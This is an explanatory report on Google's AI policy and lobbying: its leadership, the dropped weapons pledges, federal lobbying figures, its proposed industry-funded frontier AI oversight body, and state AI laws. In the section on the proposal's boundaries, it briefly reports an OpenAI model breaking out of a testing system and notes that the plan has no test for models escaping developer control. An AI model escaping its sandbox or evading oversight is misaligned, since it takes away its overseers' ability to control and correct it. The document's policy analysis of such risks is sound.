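# Google's Global Affairs division: Alphabet's AI policy and lobbying

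## How Alphabet's policy division is organised and what it spends

Global Affairs is the division of Google, and of its parent company Alphabet, that handles legal matters, content policy and relations with governments. Google builds the Gemini family of AI models through its research lab, Google DeepMind. It also designs AI chips, rents out computing power and puts AI answers in its search engine, so almost any rule about AI affects some part of its business. Lawmakers in Washington, the US states and Brussels are now writing such rules, and Global Affairs tries to shape them. Its requests concern who should oversee frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time), whether states may pass their own AI laws, how governments should treat copyright and chip exports, and how the EU should apply its AI Act.

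### Who runs the division

Kent Walker, a former federal prosecutor, joined Google as general counsel in 2006 and has run Global Affairs since 2018. Some articles still call Walker general counsel, but Halimah DeLaine Prado took over that post in 2020. Alphabet's filings to shareholders have listed Walker as president of global affairs, chief legal officer and company secretary. Walker is therefore responsible both for what Google tells governments about AI and for keeping the company out of legal trouble.

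The lobbying and policy arm is called Government Affairs and Public Policy. Karan Bhatia, a former deputy US trade representative, took it over in 2018 and ran it through the first years of AI legislation. Google DeepMind has its own policy head, Owen Larter, so governments hear from Google on AI through more than one office. Larter's contributor page at the legal site Lawfare gives his title as senior director and head of policy and public affairs.

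Walker's lawyers also defend Google in the US antitrust cases. One federal judge ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and another ruled in 2025 that it had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising technology market.

This litigation led to a complaint about how Google handled evidence. For years, Google's internal chats were automatically deleted after a day unless an employee turned the history on, and Google left that choice to staff even when the law required them to keep records. Judge James Donato, who heard Epic Games' case over Google's app store, found in 2023 that the company had failed to preserve evidence. In 2024, a group of advocacy organisations asked the State Bar of California to investigate Walker over the practice. Google replied that it takes its duty to preserve documents seriously and had handed over millions of them.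 Amit Mehta, the judge in the search case, sharply criticised the company's practices but declined to impose sanctions.

### Google's rules for its own AI

Google wrote its AI Principles after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recounts. Google gave up the project. That June, chief executive Sundar Pichai published the Principles, which set out aims for the company's AI work and named four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms.

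In March 2019 Walker announced an eight-member external advisory council to decide what the Principles meant in hard cases. Employees immediately objected to the inclusion of Kay Coles James, then president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her public positions on transgender rights and immigration. Their letter, quoted in a Verge report carried on techyes, argued that the appointment "elevates and endorses her views". Removing James would have angered conservatives who already distrusted the company. Google dissolved the whole council little more than a week after announcing it. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research project and had helped organise a staff walkout, later wrote that after Google dissolved the council, managers told her to "abandon" her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay, according to the AI Now Institute's *Google walkout organizer leaves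 company after claims of retaliation*. Google denied retaliating.

With no outside council, Google continued to review its projects internally. Its Responsible Innovation team checked more than 500 projects in 2023, including the chatbot Bard. Early in 2024, the team's founder, Jen Gennai, left abruptly, and Google moved 90% of the team to trust and safety, a group within Global Affairs. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that Google promised to continue the reviews but gave little detail on how.

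Google made the larger change in February 2025, when it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance. The post explaining the decision, co-written by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". It argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Human Rights Watch said it showed why voluntary rules are no substitute for law, since a company can drop the limits it sets for itself.

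The text that replaced the pledges is much softer. Google (2025), in its responsibility report of that month, describes the Principles as an emphasis on "bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative progress". An outsider could apply the old text by asking whether a given product was a weapon, but the new test is whether Google has weighed benefits against harms with suitable care, which only Google can tell.

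Google's military work then grew quickly. By December 2025 the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a Gemini-based platform open to all defence staff, and in March 2026 Google deployed Gemini agents there for unclassified work, as IBTimes UK also reports. On May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* later reported two researchers' departures and renewed questions about the oversight Google says it applies to such contracts.

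There is a case for Google's decision to drop the ban. Many people think democratic governments should have good AI for defence, and a blanket ban written in the heat of the Maven dispute may have been a poor guide to that. Human Rights Watch objects to how easily the ban was dropped, and that ease is hard to dispute, whether or not the ban was wise. Google made the pledge on its own and withdrew it the same way less than seven years later. This history is relevant to any scheme that relies heavily on AI companies to police themselves, including the industry-funded oversight body that Google proposed in June 2026.

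### The transfer of the responsibility team

In late August 2026, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into Global Affairs. Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the move. Most other accounts derive from her article, including Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a short summary in an e-commerce newsletter. The transfer was part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Three weeks before Woo's article, Pichai and Hassabis had announced other changes at DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026).

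The team tests whether Google's models would give real help to someone trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Results of either kind can be awkward for a company because they may be grounds for delaying a model or passing a law.

Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and limit their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that the move could hurt threat detection, because testers who lose touch with a model's developers may learn of a new ability late. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

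Google's reply is somewhat persuasive. Trust and safety was already part of Global Affairs, and a model that is tested in one place and released through a dozen products needs someone to monitor it in all of them. Testers who report to the lab that built the model are hardly independent either.

Google had argued the opposite two years earlier. In April 2024, *Building for our AI future* announced that Pichai was moving Responsible AI teams from the research division into DeepMind, to put them closer to where the company builds its models. Google owes an explanation of why that closeness matters less now, when the models are far more capable. Its reply also doesn't address the conflict of interest that staff had in mind. Global Affairs argues to legislators about how dangerous frontier models are and what testing the law should require, and the people who produce evidence on that question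 now report into the same division. Nobody has shown that Global Affairs has suppressed or softened a result, but the arrangement is only a few months old, and an outsider would have trouble detecting such interference.

### What Alphabet spends on federal lobbying

Alphabet's spending on federal lobbying is public because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists to report to Congress within 20 days of the end of each quarter. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) notes that one TikTok company had missed the July 20 deadline as of the next morning. Each company must give a good-faith estimate of everything it spent on federal lobbying, including the relevant share of staff pay and the fees of outside firms. It must also list its lobbyists, the subjects and bills they worked on, and the parts of government they contacted.

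Companies disclose one total for lobbying, without breaking it down by issue. Google's lobbyists work on AI, but also on privacy, trade, digital taxes, online safety and content moderation, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes of big technology companies generally. Any figure from outside Alphabet for its spending on AI lobbying is therefore a guess.

Alphabet's lobbying spending is rising. Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the role of money in politics, used the filings to calculate that Alphabet spent $16.62 million in 2025, up 12% on the year before, in an analysis covered by Raw Story. That implies about $14.8 million for 2024. Minkin (2025), in *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms*, counted $12.2 million in the first nine months of 2025, an 11% rise.

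The group's 2026 figures come from two Issue One analyses: *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) for the first quarter and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) for the second.

| Company | January–March 2026 ($ million) | April–June 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 |
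| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Alphabet ranks second on Issue One's list, which leaves out Amazon. Bloomberg's totals for 2025, reproduced in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), put Meta first at $26.29 million and Amazon second at $17.89 million. Alphabet comes third even on Issue One's higher count. Specialist AI companies spend much less on lobbying, but their spending is growing faster. Anthropic and OpenAI both spent record amounts in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Alphabet outspent the two combined by about $2 million.

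The number of lobbyists Alphabet paid for rose even more sharply, from 88 in the first quarter to 111 in the second. The combined count for the six companies in the table rose only from 307 to 324, so the other five together had six fewer. Most companies of this size hire outside firms whose lobbyists also serve other clients, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean many hours of lobbying. But Alphabet's spending also rose by more than a quarter over the same period.

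Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, so Alphabet spent less than that. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts combined third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That increase implies that the three spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures total $4.4 million. The two watchdogs are evidently counting different filings, so their figures should not be combined in one series.

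Figures for Google also differ. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, puts Google's lobbying spending at about $6.5 million for the first half of 2026. Issue One's figures for the two quarters add up to $9.4 million for Alphabet. The most likely explanation is that the newspaper counted only Google, while Issue One included Alphabet's other subsidiaries. Alphabet files its disclosures through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube, according to *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026), so Google's own filings don't cover all of Alphabet's spending.

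The Financial Times's figures for the other companies in its article fit this explanation. Its half-year totals for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no comparable collection of subsidiaries, match Issue One's almost exactly. Its figure for Microsoft, which does have one, is again lower than Issue One's, at about $5 million against $5.6 million. Bloomberg's 2025 total for Alphabet, $13.10 million, is $3.5 million below Issue One's, probably for the same reason. These comparisons don't prove the explanation, but it fits the pattern better than an error by either source would.

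On the narrower count, Google's spending in the second quarter of 2026 equalled its highest quarterly total since 2020, according to *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تنفق ملايين الدولارات على «جماعات الضغط»* (2026), the Arabic version of the Financial Times article, which ran in the newspaper Al Bayan. Google said in the article that it wants federal legislation that strengthens American leadership in AI and ensures responsible development. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in the same article that the companies wanted not only to block bills but also to get government policy that actively supports them. Kak thought they had had a good quarter, though they had failed to get Congress to stop states regulating AI.

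### What the totals leave out

Federal disclosures do not cover lobbying in state capitals, where Google has worked on bills including some on chatbots. They also omit most of what Minkin calls "soft power", the money that technology companies put into universities, philanthropy and the media.

Trade associations report their lobbying separately from Google. Google belongs to TechNet, which reported $440,000 of federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and NetChoice, which reported $60,000. The NetChoice figure greatly understates its activity, because its main tactic is suing states over their internet laws. Google also helps fund Chamber of Progress, an association created by Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive. Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. That may well be true, but a funder rarely needs a veto over a group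 that already agrees with it. Google's own lobbying form does not show which of an association's campaigns Google's money helped pay for.

Research funding is harder to judge. In 2023 Google started the Digital Futures Project, which included a $20 million fund from its charitable arm, Google.org, for think tanks and universities studying AI policy. Brookings, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the R Street Institute were among the first recipients. The grants may affect which questions get studied, and many of the experts a legislator might consult may have taken Google's money. Altered findings are a less realistic concern. The recipients disagree with one another and often with Google, and a grant is not evidence that any of them changed a finding.

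Google also commissions economic studies, such as those by the consultancy Public First, which estimate what its products and AI in general add to a country's economy. Its policy staff can cite these to that country's government. Google.org's spending on training supports this policy work less directly. In 2024 it put $75 million into AI training for Americans, and Pichai announced a further $120 million for AI education worldwide. The programmes train people, and they also give Google something to offer when a minister or governor asks what AI will do to jobs.

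The forms do not list access to senior officials as a cost. Issue One alleges that the White House intervened to spare Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. Election money is also separate, and Google is less prominent there than some rivals. Minkin named Meta and investors such as OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, but not Google, as backers of the new technology-funded political committees in late 2025.

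## Who should oversee the most capable AI models

Google wants a private body, funded by AI companies and supervised by a federal agency, to oversee frontier models. Before taking this position, it argued for years that existing laws and agencies could deal with AI and that a dedicated regulator would be a mistake.

### How Google's answer changed

Google's 2019 white paper, *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, argued that self-regulation and co-regulation would suffice "in the vast majority of instances". Google asked governments to clarify how AI systems should explain their decisions, how to judge fairness, what safety checks to expect, when a human must stay involved, and who is liable for harm. It mostly requested guidance, but also suggested safety certification marks for critical applications. Charina Chou, a co-author, said at the time that it wasn't "super obvious what things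 should be regulated", according to Biometric Update's *White paper lays out Google position on government involvement in AI*.

A year later, Pichai sounded firmer, telling an audience in Brussels that there was "no question" AI needed regulation, though governments did not always have to "start from scratch". Drozdiak (2020) reported in *‘A.I. needs to be regulated’* that he thought existing privacy and medical-device rules were a good foundation in some areas, but wanted new rules for self-driving cars. In a Financial Times article the same day, covered in The Next Web's *Sundar Pichai says AI should be regulated, asks governments to step up* (2020), he wrote that companies could not simply let market forces decide how people use AI. The EU was weeks away from publishing its own plans for AI legislation, so the practical question was what kind of law to write.

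By 2023, chatbots had led policymakers in Washington to consider the same question. In *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, Walker (2023) called for "proportional, risk-based regulation" and suggested that leading companies form a Global Forum on AI. The accompanying white paper, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, recommended that governments tell sectoral regulators to update their existing regimes for AI.

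Google called this idea a "hub-and-spoke approach" in June 2023, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked how to hold AI systems accountable. The standards agency NIST would be the hub, supplying technical expertise to the regulators of banks, hospitals and other industries. Google preferred this to a "Department of AI", according to Newsio (2023), while OpenAI's Sam Altman was promoting a new agency that would license the technology. OnMSFT reported that Walker thought licensing large models was worth exploring, but that the government needed a broader approach covering every sector.

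The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* objected that NIST has no power to enforce anything. Google could answer that enforcement is the job of the spokes, the sectoral regulators. A banking regulator can punish a bank that uses AI badly, and it knows more about banking than an AI department would. But this answer fails for frontier models, because a lab that trains a general-purpose model falls outside sectors such as banking and health care, and no sectoral regulator is responsible for checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

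Google held to its position for another year. Walker (2024), in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, compared an AI regulator to a "Department of Engines" and proposed to "make every agency an AI agency". In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) distinguished everyday applications, such as chatbots, from frontier models. Google still wanted existing law, amended where needed, for everyday applications. For frontier models it now proposed a new body, the frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), because recent advances in cybersecurity and biology had shown the need for safeguards. The change fills the gap in the hub-and-spoke plan, although the new body would be private.

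### How the FARO would work

AI companies would fund the FARO. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not specify the proportions. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise the FARO. The FARO would maintain standards and benchmarks for building, testing and deploying frontier models, and its staff could hold security clearances to work with classified information.

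A company would become a member by developing a frontier model, which at first could mean a model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Google considers this threshold a poor measure of risk and wants NIST or the FARO to replace it promptly with a test of what a model can do.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Google's plan would take it through roughly these steps:

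1. The company joins the FARO, because its model is at three times the initial threshold. Under the later capability test, the same model would count only if it could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google doesn't explain what would happen if the company refused to join.
2. It publishes a safety framework. This must set tiers of risk with matching precautions, and cover the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the response to serious incidents, and internal oversight. The company writes the framework itself, and Google mentions no right for the FARO to reject it.
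3. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. The auditor works from a standard set of documents, such as model cards. The company can respond to findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalises the report, which goes to the FARO in confidence. A company could train and release a model between two audits.
4. If the model advances the state of the art in a sensitive national-security field, the company notifies the federal government and gives it early access. Google attaches no power to forbid release.
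5. Before releasing a "materially new" frontier model, the company attests to the FARO that it followed its framework and applied suitable standards for testing and reducing risk. This is the natural point at which to stop a release. Google wants the FARO to "standardize and verify" safety practices before launch, but doesn't say whether the company must wait for approval or what the penalty is for a false attestation.
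6. The company releases the model. Under the reciprocity agreements that Google hopes for, other countries would automatically accept the FARO's verification.

Once the FARO has adopted technical standards, it could require audits of the model itself, but Google does not say that a failed audit would block release.

In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared five companies' proposals and read Google's plan as certification, without a discretionary government power to stop a release. That is the better reading of the plan as written, since Walker (2026) described the audits as "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. But Congress could add a power to block releases without contradicting the plan, because Google wants the FARO to "enforce" safety measures and the bodies it cites as precedents make binding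 rules. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues found that Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block releases, while Meta rejects any pre-release review.

On July 14, 2026, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon followed with a tougher proposal, under which companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deploying a model in the US. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls this "Google's proposal", but it differs from the white paper on the most important point. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that summer on independent testing and a US-led body, but disagreed about Washington's role. Google's own leaders had not settled that question either.

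### Google's case for a private body

In July 2026, Walker made the case for a private testing body on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from Lawfare and the University of Texas School of Law (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Walker argued that models advance every few months, while a rule written into law can stay fixed for years. A private body could revise its tests as models change. It could also pay computer scientists market salaries, which a government agency struggles to do. National laboratories and classified agencies would continue their own testing alongside it.

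The argument for a shared body is serious because regulators can't judge safety tests they don't understand, and most of the people who understand them work for AI companies. A shared body would also spare each lab from inventing its own standards and make the labs' results easier to compare.

Google also relies on precedent, mainly FINRA, which regulates US brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the power grid under a federal energy regulator. These bodies show that private experts can write workable rules under public supervision, but both have legal backing. A firm generally can't deal in securities with the American public unless it belongs to FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. NERC's standards were voluntary for decades, until a 2003 blackout across the northeastern US and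 Canada led Congress to make them enforceable.

Two of Google's other examples fit badly. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board because it had lost faith in accountants' self-regulation after the Enron scandal. The SEC appoints the board's five members, and only two may be accountants. State boards, not the American Medical Association, license and regulate doctors, and doctors need not join the association. The precedents therefore support a private body with compulsory membership and real penalties much more than they support voluntary audits.

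### Too close to industry, or too hard on rivals?

In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) objects that the regulated companies would fund the FARO, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. Google also wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". Gondwe worries that a regulator with this mandate would find it hard to delay a model when the evidence is incomplete. Gondwe proposes a public-interest majority on the board, funding required by law and administered independently, public summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between the FARO and the companies.

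The Council on Foreign Relations' experts also worry about industry funding. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They would fund the writing of standards only with non-industry money, but let the companies pay for shared testing equipment.

When Frazier raised similar worries in the interview, Walker said a FARO should learn from earlier bodies about "composition, the board, tools, incentives". He acknowledged the problem but didn't solve it. Gondwe's remedies would keep the main advantages of Google's proposal, since a body with a public majority can still pay market salaries and revise its tests quickly. The white paper's promise to keep audit reports confidential is harder to defend, because a published summary could omit the findings that would help attackers.

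Gondwe's other complaint is that Google decides which harms deserve a new institution. Its proposal assigns cyberattacks and biological weapons to the FARO but leaves slower harms, such as a local newsroom losing readers to AI summaries or managers using software to rank and dismiss staff, to laws designed for a single identifiable wrong. Google can fairly reply that a body of weapons and security specialists would be a poor judge of newsroom economics. Google also proposes some new federal duties outside the FARO, including watermarks on AI-generated media and protections for children who use chatbots.

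But the boundary is questionable even for frontier models. The white paper's capability test covers cyberattacks and weapons, and has no separate category for a model that escapes its developer's control. Frazier asked Walker about this danger after an OpenAI model broke out of a testing system in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A model able to do that would probably qualify as frontier because of its hacking ability, but Google's plan doesn't clearly require anyone to test whether it reliably stays within its instructions.

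The opposite criticism is that the rules would protect large firms from competition. Frazier raised the possibility of a "regulatory moat" with Walker, and asked whether standards shaped by today's labs would discourage riskier research that might lead to something better. Walker replied that the FARO should regulate outputs and let developers choose their methods, and that the aim was "open innovation", not control by a small group.

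The threshold gives Walker some support, because few small companies can afford 10^26 operations. But the later capability test could bring in smaller firms, because smaller models are becoming more capable, as Walker pointed out in the same interview. An annual audit costs Google almost nothing relative to its revenue, but the expense could matter to a new company with one model. If foreign governments also accepted the FARO's verification, membership would be worth more to the firms that already had it.

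The two criticisms are compatible. Incumbents could write standards they already meet but newcomers would find expensive. Gondwe's public majority would help with both problems, and so would audit requirements that grow with a company's size and its model's abilities.

### Have Google's earlier promises held?

At first, the FARO would depend largely on companies keeping their word, since each would write its own framework and attest that it had followed it. Google has made public promises of this kind since 2023.

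In July 2023, Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House to test models before release, including with outside experts, and to publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models. That month Google also founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum supports safety research and publishes guidance, which Google now suggests the FARO could use. The Forum is not a regulator and does not license or block its members' models.

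In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments and whether outsiders, including governments, took part in testing. Google kept its promise to publish a framework. Google DeepMind had released its first Frontier Safety Framework days before the summit and has since revised it several times.

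The record on openness is worse. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card. It called the release experimental and said documentation would follow when the model became generally available. The card appeared 22 days after the release, on April 16. It was only six pages long and had little detail on dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller version on April 28.

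In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK AI Security Institute.

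A safety report is meant to let outsiders judge a model that people are using, and for three weeks they couldn't. Google explained the delay by saying the model was "experimental", a label it had chosen itself. Google can argue that the delay didn't technically break its White House or Seoul commitments, because neither set a deadline for reports. The late model card also doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests.

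The FARO plan has the same weakness. It requires an attestation before the release of a "materially new" model but doesn't define "release" or "materially new". If companies decide what those words mean, the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro will happen again. A law could prevent this by counting any public access as a release.

### What Washington has done so far

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on June 2, 2026, just over three weeks before Google published its white paper. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order's aims as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation and hardening information systems against attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the order set up a voluntary collaboration with labs including Google. According to PPC Land, a draft had given the government 90 days to review models before release, but the signed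 order cut this to 30 after industry pushback. In its plan, Google supports this early access and would add the FARO's standards and audits to it.

OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three planned to launch it without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, which was part of Google's plan, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but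 its enforcement powers were undecided.

This version leaves out federal supervision, which was Google's best answer to the charge that industry would police itself. Google can still argue that a private body is better than waiting for Washington to act.

The White House settled for another promise from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, Pichai and the leaders of five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*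 (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as telling companies to police themselves.

The accord requires an external auditor to assess whether a company's controls work, while the first FARO audits proposed in Google's white paper would check only whether the company followed its own process. Google has therefore accepted a stronger audit in principle, though nobody can compel it to carry one out.

People in Washington had been discussing much tougher ideas since the summer. In July, Frazier told Walker that these included kill switches and government ownership of AI companies. Frazier asked how congressional staff should view the kill-switch idea. Walker said the goal was to build safe models and never reach a "break glass" moment, and that clear standards and testing were the best way to do so. Neither Walker nor the white paper explained who could stop a model that failed those tests.

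## Whether states may pass their own AI laws

Google wants Congress to set one national standard for frontier models and override state laws on the same subject, which is known as federal preemption. Congress had not done so by December 2026, and states have written most of America's binding AI rules. Google has responded to those rules one bill at a time.

### Google's case for one national standard

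Early in 2025, the White House asked for advice on its planned AI Action Plan. In March, Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) recommended "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". Google argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow AI development, and that a single framework could concentrate on national security, which is the federal government's job.

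The security argument is the stronger of the two because federal agencies, unlike state legislatures, have the classified knowledge to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

When state rules differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. For example, Oregon's new chatbot law requires a reminder to children every three hours and Hawaii's generally requires one every hour, so a company that follows Hawaii's rule satisfies both. Differing definitions cost more, because lawyers must work out state by state whether a law covers a given product. In *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and found that their definitions varied widely.

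In its comments, Google asked federal agencies to create "voluntary technical evaluations" and help develop standards for frontier models. Preempting state laws on those terms would have replaced binding state duties with voluntary federal ones. Google didn't propose the FARO until fifteen months later.

In the same comments, Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step in building or using an AI system should be liable for that step. Under this approach, if a recruitment firm built a screening tool on Gemini and the tool unfairly rejected older applicants, the firm would be liable for how it screened people, because it chose the task and could check the results. Google would have to give the firm documentation about the model. Google also said developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users".

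Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* applied Google's rule to a harder case, in which someone uses a future version of Gemini to create a new pathogen. Google would not want to be held responsible. But a terrorist, unlike a recruitment firm, will not monitor the tool or pay damages, and the developer may be the only company that could have prevented the misuse. The rule therefore works much better for everyday products than for the catastrophes that frontier laws aim to prevent.

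Some small companies dispute even the everyday case. Aidgentic, an automation agency, told Hawaii senators in February 2026 that the important safeguards are inside the model, where a business building on it can't fix them. It wanted providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be liable. Its statement is in the same file as Hawaii's *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026).

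Google's principle protects it less when it runs the product itself. In March 2026 a father sued the company over his son's suicide, alleging that Gemini had also urged the son to prepare a mass killing, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). Google both built the model and runs the chatbot, so it can't blame another company for how the model was deployed.

### What the states have passed

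States argue that Congress has passed no general AI law, so if it overrode state laws without replacing them, it would remove the duties that exist.

California tried first, with SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe. Google opposed the bill (EMEA Tribune, *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal*, 2025), as did Chamber of Progress and TechNet, two trade groups that Google supports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, but he said a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress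 did not act.

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Google could now be breaking the law if it documented a new frontier model three weeks late, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 53 even though the bill dropped the audits and the special liability for catastrophes.

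New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, requiring large developers to write safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Technology trade groups pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or weaken it. Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the amendments followed in March 2026. They limited the law to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as in California. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, and moved the start of enforcement to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

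In its June 2026 white paper, Google says it has "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks", along with transparency and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both fit that description, but Google doesn't name any bills or give dates. The timing matters because an endorsement can win votes before a bill passes but carries little risk for the company afterwards. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, news reports described it as the first major AI developer to do so. The legislature passed the bill five days later, so any public endorsement from Google before passage would have come within those five days. In March 2025, Google had asked the federal government to override state laws of this kind. Preferring a federal law is consistent with accepting state laws until one passes, but Google should say which bills it supported and when.

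Colorado took a different approach with its 2024 AI Act, which requires both developers and the businesses using their systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. Industry groups pushed for changes and a delay. Talks collapsed in August 2025, largely over how to divide liability between developers and their customers, a question Google had also raised in its White House comments. The legislature moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026 without changing the duties, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), published in April, still gave June 30 as the date for the main provisions.

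### Attempts to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists acting for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. It covered much more than frontier models, which were the focus of Google's written request in March. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

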